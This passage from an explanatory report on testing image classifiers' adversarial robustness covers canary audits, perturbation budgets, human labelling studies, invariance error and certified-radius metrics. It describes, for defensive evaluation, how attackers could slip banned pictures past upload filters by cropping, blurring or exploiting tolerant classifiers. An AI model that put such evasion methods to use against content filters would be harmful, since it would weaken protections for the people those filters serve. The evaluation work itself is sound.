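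3. Take the 500 images with the lowest estimates, which is 1% of the training data, and replace their true labels with the runner-up.
4. Train the model again from scratch on the changed data.
5. If the new model gives a canary its planted label, run PGD towards the true label with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and record the smallest one that restores it.

For example, at a budget of 8/255, an image with a lead of 2 and a gradient total of 50 has an estimate of about 0.4. An image with a lead of 3 and a gradient total of 120 has an estimate of about −0.8, so it is the better canary despite its larger lead.

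The table compares canaries with an ordinary attack on correctly classified test images. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong.

| Training | Ordinary attack succeeds | Canaries given the planted label | True label restored on those canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

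The ordinary attack succeeded about equally often against all three networks, but the share of canaries restored differed by up to 27 percentage points. With PGD training, a change of 4/255 was enough to restore 61% of the canaries that had taken the planted label.

Jung and Szyller also audited randomized smoothing. The mean certified radius was 0.449 on regular images and 0.061 on canaries. No attack restored a true label within a certified radius, so the certificates were valid. The canaries' radii were small because a slight change could reverse many of the classifier's answers on them.

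### Whether mislabelled images say anything about ordinary ones

The figures of 36.82% and 91.10% measure different things. The ordinary attack causes errors on a normal test set, while the canary attack restores correct answers on images that the auditors chose because their labels were easy to change. Attackers rarely want to restore a true label. It also isn't surprising that the planted labels are easy to reverse, since they contradict what the network learned from thousands of similar images.

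To see how much planting the canaries mattered, Jung and Szyller matched each one with a training image of the same class and a similar estimate, but did not change that image's label. The PGD-trained network still gave 119 of these 500 controls the runner-up label. The attack restored the true label on 118 of the 119, with a smaller average change than the canaries needed (2.82/255 versus 3.87/255).

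So these wrong answers were easy to reverse even without planted labels. Planting mainly made them more common, since the network gave the runner-up label to 67.4% of canaries but only 23.8% of controls. The audit shows that some ordinary images are very close to the boundary, but not that 91% of ordinary images have a hidden weakness. The paper doesn't report an ordinary attack on the controls that the network labelled correctly, which would be a more useful comparison.

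Another experiment repeated each canary in the training data. Going from one copy to ten raised the share of canaries that the network gave the planted label from 25.0% to 60.2%, but the share of those on which the attack restored the true label fell from 65.6% to 35.9%. Repetition apparently makes the network more tolerant of small changes to mislabeled inputs, as training does for correctly labeled ones.

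The 65.6% recovery rate for single copies is well below the main audit's 91.1%, although both used the same selection rule and kind of training. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Three runs of the main audit with different random seeds gave 88.5% to 91.1%, so random variation in training is unlikely to be the cause. The exact recovery rate evidently depends on details of the set-up.

Only someone who can retrain the model can run this audit, and the retrained model differs slightly from the one in use. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 81.2% with canaries and 84.2% without. Based on the controls, a simpler test would be to rank ordinary images by the same estimate and attack those with the lowest values.

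### Derive the budget from the task

The canary audit tests for answers that change too easily. To find excessive tolerance, a tester also has to question the perturbation budget and the labels.

If a test allows changes large enough to alter an input's true label, part of a high score comes from wrong answers. The tester should therefore first write down what an attacker can change and what must stay the same for the attack to be worthwhile. For example, an altered malware file must still do its harm, and a banned picture sent past an upload filter must still be recognisable to the people who want to see it, so the attacker may be able to crop it heavily or change its colours.

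If the tester uses a norm, a small trial can show which budgets are reasonable. People try to turn about 50 inputs into another class within each of several candidate budgets, and others label the results. If the labelers see the new class, the budget is too large for that input. Even 0.3, the smaller ℓ∞ budget that Tramèr and colleagues tested, was too large for many of their digits.

Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 means little unless you know the data, because all the other inputs might lie within that distance, or none of them. They also warn that results on standard collections such as CIFAR-10 may not hold for other data, so the test inputs should resemble those the classifier will receive.

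The tester should also measure how far each attacked input is from the original. The faulty evaluation that Fort described changed inputs by more than its limit allowed and put the defence's accuracy near zero. With the limit enforced, Fort measured accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, although for a stronger version of the defence.

### Have people label the attacked inputs

Even with a sensible budget, an attack may change some true labels. People should label every attacked input counted as a failure, because the classifier's new answer may be correct. They should also label a random sample of the inputs on which the classifier kept its answer, because some of those answers may now be wrong. A different group should label the originals, since people mislabel some unaltered pictures too.

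Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, provide software and instructions for running human checks online. They designed the system for attacks that have no norm limit and instead recolour or redraw a picture. A study works like this:

1. Recruit people who report normal colour vision and fluent English.
2. Show five colour-vision images. Anyone who gets one wrong leaves the study, with some pay.
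3. Explain the task and show six pairs of pictures. A participant must identify the modified picture in at least five.
4. Show 50 untouched and 50 attacked pictures, chosen at random for each participant, who rates each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").
5. Mix in six attention checks. Three are badly distorted pictures, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Discard the results of anyone who fails two or more.

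These checks remove many people. Across six studies, Fazlija and colleagues invited 599 people and kept the results of 346. Many had reported normal colour vision but failed the colour-vision test, some probably because they weren't paying attention.

The researchers simulated smaller groups and found that about 50 participants gave stable averages. They then used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures differ by less than 0.2. An ordinary statistical test might show no clear difference between the two just because there were too few ratings.

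None of the six attacks passed. The least noticeable, AdvPP, had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for real pictures in the same study. That gap is more than five times the allowed difference. The test was demanding because the attacks had to fool an adversarially trained network, which may have required more visible changes.

However, these ratings don't measure whether a picture's true label has changed, which Fazlija and colleagues treat as a separate condition in their definition of a successful attack. One attack produced entirely new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, so the true labels may well have changed in some cases. A tester who wants to check labels can keep the recruitment, screening and random assignment, but should ask participants which class each picture belongs to.

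### Test pairs whose true label changes

Ordinary attacks rarely find cases in which the answer should have changed but didn't, so the tester has to create them:

1. Choose inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose labels people agree on.
2. Alter each one towards another class within the budget, by hand or with a program. For text, inserting "not" may be enough.
3. Have people label the results, and keep only the pairs in which they agree on a new label.
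4. Measure how often the classifier keeps the old label. This share is its invariance error.

To compare models fairly, the tester should create the pairs without consulting either model and test both on the same pairs. A second set tailored to each model better shows what a determined attacker could do. If skilled people can't create such pairs within the budget, that is good evidence that the budget is small enough.

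This test also catches classifiers that ignore their input. Under Gosch and colleagues' definitions, a classifier that always gives the same answer has no adversarial error, because no attack can change its answer. But it keeps the old label on every pair in this test, so its invariance error is 100%.

### Attack the whole defence

A deployed classifier usually sits behind other steps, such as resizing, compression, random noise or a detector. The tester should attack the whole system, using expectation over transformation for random steps and a smooth approximation for any step that blocks gradients.

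*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), describes why testing a defence only against known attacks isn't enough. Researchers defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one. Adding a detector doesn't easily solve the problem, because detecting adversarial examples reliably is as hard as classifying them correctly.

The report should also state how many attempts an attacker gets, because repeated attempts make a random defence easier to beat.

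### Try changes the defence was not built for

Attackers can use changes that the developer didn't train against. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 inputs that the system was uncertain about, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

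A tester should therefore set aside several kinds of change before training and use them only in the test. These changes should include edits that anyone can make, such as mirroring a picture or covering part of it. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover attacks that rotate or shift an image.

Test results should include the classifier's accuracy under each kind of change and the share of inputs it classifies correctly under all of them, because an attacker can use whichever kind works. If each of three kinds of change fools the classifier on a different 10% of inputs, it is 90% accurate under each kind but classifies only 70% of inputs correctly under all three.

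### Report the weak cases as well as the average

Researchers often report the average certified radius of smoothed classifiers, counting wrong answers as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier that always gives the same answer can achieve an arbitrarily large average, given enough noisy copies of each input.

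One example has two equally common classes and noise with σ = 1. A classifier that always predicts the same class is right on half the inputs and gives all noisy copies of an input the same label. A second classifier is right on every input and gives 90% of the noisy copies the same label.

| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Classifier that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
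| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average, because the certified radius grows very quickly as agreement approaches 100%. Raising agreement from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the radius as raising it from nothing to 76%.

Sun and colleagues found that several training methods designed for smoothing gave classifiers a higher average radius than plain training on noisy images did, but made them worse on difficult images. They achieved the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at the time by discarding difficult images during training and giving more weight to easy ones. An attacker can choose difficult inputs, so these methods may make a filter easier to get past while improving its published score.

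Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of agreement among noisy copies. A tester can also report the distribution of certified radii or, for a classifier without certificates, the size of the smallest successful attack found on each input. The tenth of inputs that score lowest on these measures matters more to security than the average.

The test report should list certified wrong answers separately, at several radii, because a certificate on a wrong answer guarantees that small changes to the input won't correct it. The report should also count abstentions on both untouched and attacked inputs and explain what the system does when the classifier abstains, since the system may let an attacked picture through.

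### A worked case

Suppose a team attacks a model on 1,000 inputs and the model still labels 700 correctly, for a usual robust accuracy of 70%. People then label the attacked versions of the 300 failures and agree that 90 now belong to another class. Excluding those 90 raises the score to 700/910, or 76.9%. Bartoldson and colleagues made the same kind of correction for the record-holding CIFAR-10 network.

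The correction leaves some uncertainty, because the team hasn't tested whether a different attack could fool the model on those 90 inputs without changing their true labels. Robust accuracy over the full set is still 70% if such an attack exists for all 90, but rises to 79% (790/1,000) if it exists for none. The team can narrow the range by attacking the 90 inputs again and having people check the results.

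The team also creates 200 pairs in which a modification within the budget changes the input's true label. Model A keeps the old label on 120 of them, so its invariance error is 60%. Sampling error alone makes this figure uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

Model B has a robust accuracy of 65% after the same correction and an invariance error of 20%:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
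| Wrong after an attack that keeps the true label | 23.1% | 35% |
| Wrong after a change that alters the true label | 60% | 20% |

Someone who wants to spread a particular banned picture has to keep it recognisable, so they need an attack that changes the filter's answer but not the true label. Model A is the better defence against this attack. Someone who doesn't mind which banned picture they post can start from an acceptable one and alter it until it shows something banned but the filter still allows it. Model B stops this second attack far more often than model A does.

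Gosch and colleagues combine the two kinds of error into one score:

total error = λ₁ × adversarial error + λ₂ × over-robust error,

where the developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. In this case, the adversarial errors are 23.1% and 35%, and the over-robust errors are 60% and 20%. With equal weights of 0.5, model A scores 41.6% and model B 27.5%, so B is better. If the weights reflect how often each kind of attack occurs, model B is better as soon as label-changing attacks make up more than about 23% of the total.

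An attacker who can use both methods will choose the one that works better, which succeeds 60% of the time against model A and 35% against model B. But the 60% applies only once someone has created a suitable pair. If the attacker must start from a given picture, and only one picture in five can change class within the budget, the success rate against model A falls to 12%.

### What human labels cost and how to handle disagreement

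Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a SCOOTER study costs about £215, including pay for people who fail the checks. Fifty participants provide 5,000 ratings, so each rating costs about 4p. If choosing a class costs the same as rating a picture, ten labels for each of the 300 failures in the worked case would cost about £130.

The pairs cost more because many attempts to change a label fail. In the digit experiments, one automated method changed the label people gave to 21% of images at a perturbation budget of 0.3. At that rate, the team would need about 950 attempts to get 200 pairs, and collecting ten labels per attempt would cost about £410.

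These sums are small for a company, but they apply only to inputs that anyone can judge. Judging medical scans takes doctors, and judging malware takes analysts who can work out what a file does. A company can't send suspected abuse images to casual online workers.

A language model is cheaper than human raters. GPT-4o could rate nearly 3,000 pictures for about $4.90, and it identified most pictures from four of the six attacks as modified. But it identified only 29% of the AdvPP pictures, which people also found hardest to spot. It can therefore help screen out obvious failures, but people still have to check the subtle ones.

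Before seeing the results, the team should also choose a rule for handling disagreement. If it always accepts the most common label, four votes out of ten can decide the true label. A stricter rule might require seven out of ten and put everything else in a separate "no agreement" group.

The choice can affect the score. Suppose only 60 of the 90 relabelled inputs in the worked case meet the stricter rule. If the other 30 still count as failures, model A's corrected robust accuracy is 700/940, or 74.5%. If the team excludes those 30 as well, the accuracy is 76.9%, as before. Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on inputs whose true label is unclear.

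The team can save money by starting with three votes on each failure and asking for more only where people disagree. If all three people agree on 200 of the 300 failures, and the team brings the other 100 up to ten votes each, it needs 1,600 labels instead of 3,000. Three matching votes can still be wrong by chance, so the team should also get ten votes on a sample of the inputs where people agreed.

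### What official guidance asks for

In the NIST taxonomy of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues say that results from different papers are often impossible to compare because researchers use different assumptions and methods, and they call for standard benchmarks. Researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, including with kinds of attack they didn't consider when designing it.

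The taxonomy also calls for measuring a defence's qualities together, because improving one can worsen another. It recommends a Pareto plot, which might show accuracy on one axis and robustness on the other. One defence is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. If the plot instead showed the two kinds of error in the worked case, neither model would be clearly better, and the developer would have to decide which error matters more.

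However, the taxonomy's evaluation section doesn't require testers to check whether an attack has changed the true label, or to measure invariance errors. Elsewhere, the taxonomy specifies that attacks on text must preserve its meaning and that attacks on programs or network traffic must meet technical constraints. A developer could follow the evaluation section and still report high robust accuracy for model A without discovering its 60% invariance error.

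The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal standard. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on what the system is for. Vassilev and colleagues say that testing before release can make attacks harder but can't rule them out, so organisations may need other safeguards where mistakes have serious consequences.

The developer also needs to repeat the tests after changing the training data, the noise level or the processing of uploads, since any of these changes can alter which inputs the classifier tolerates. Cullen and colleagues note that NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework and the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001 likewise treat risk assessment as continuous.
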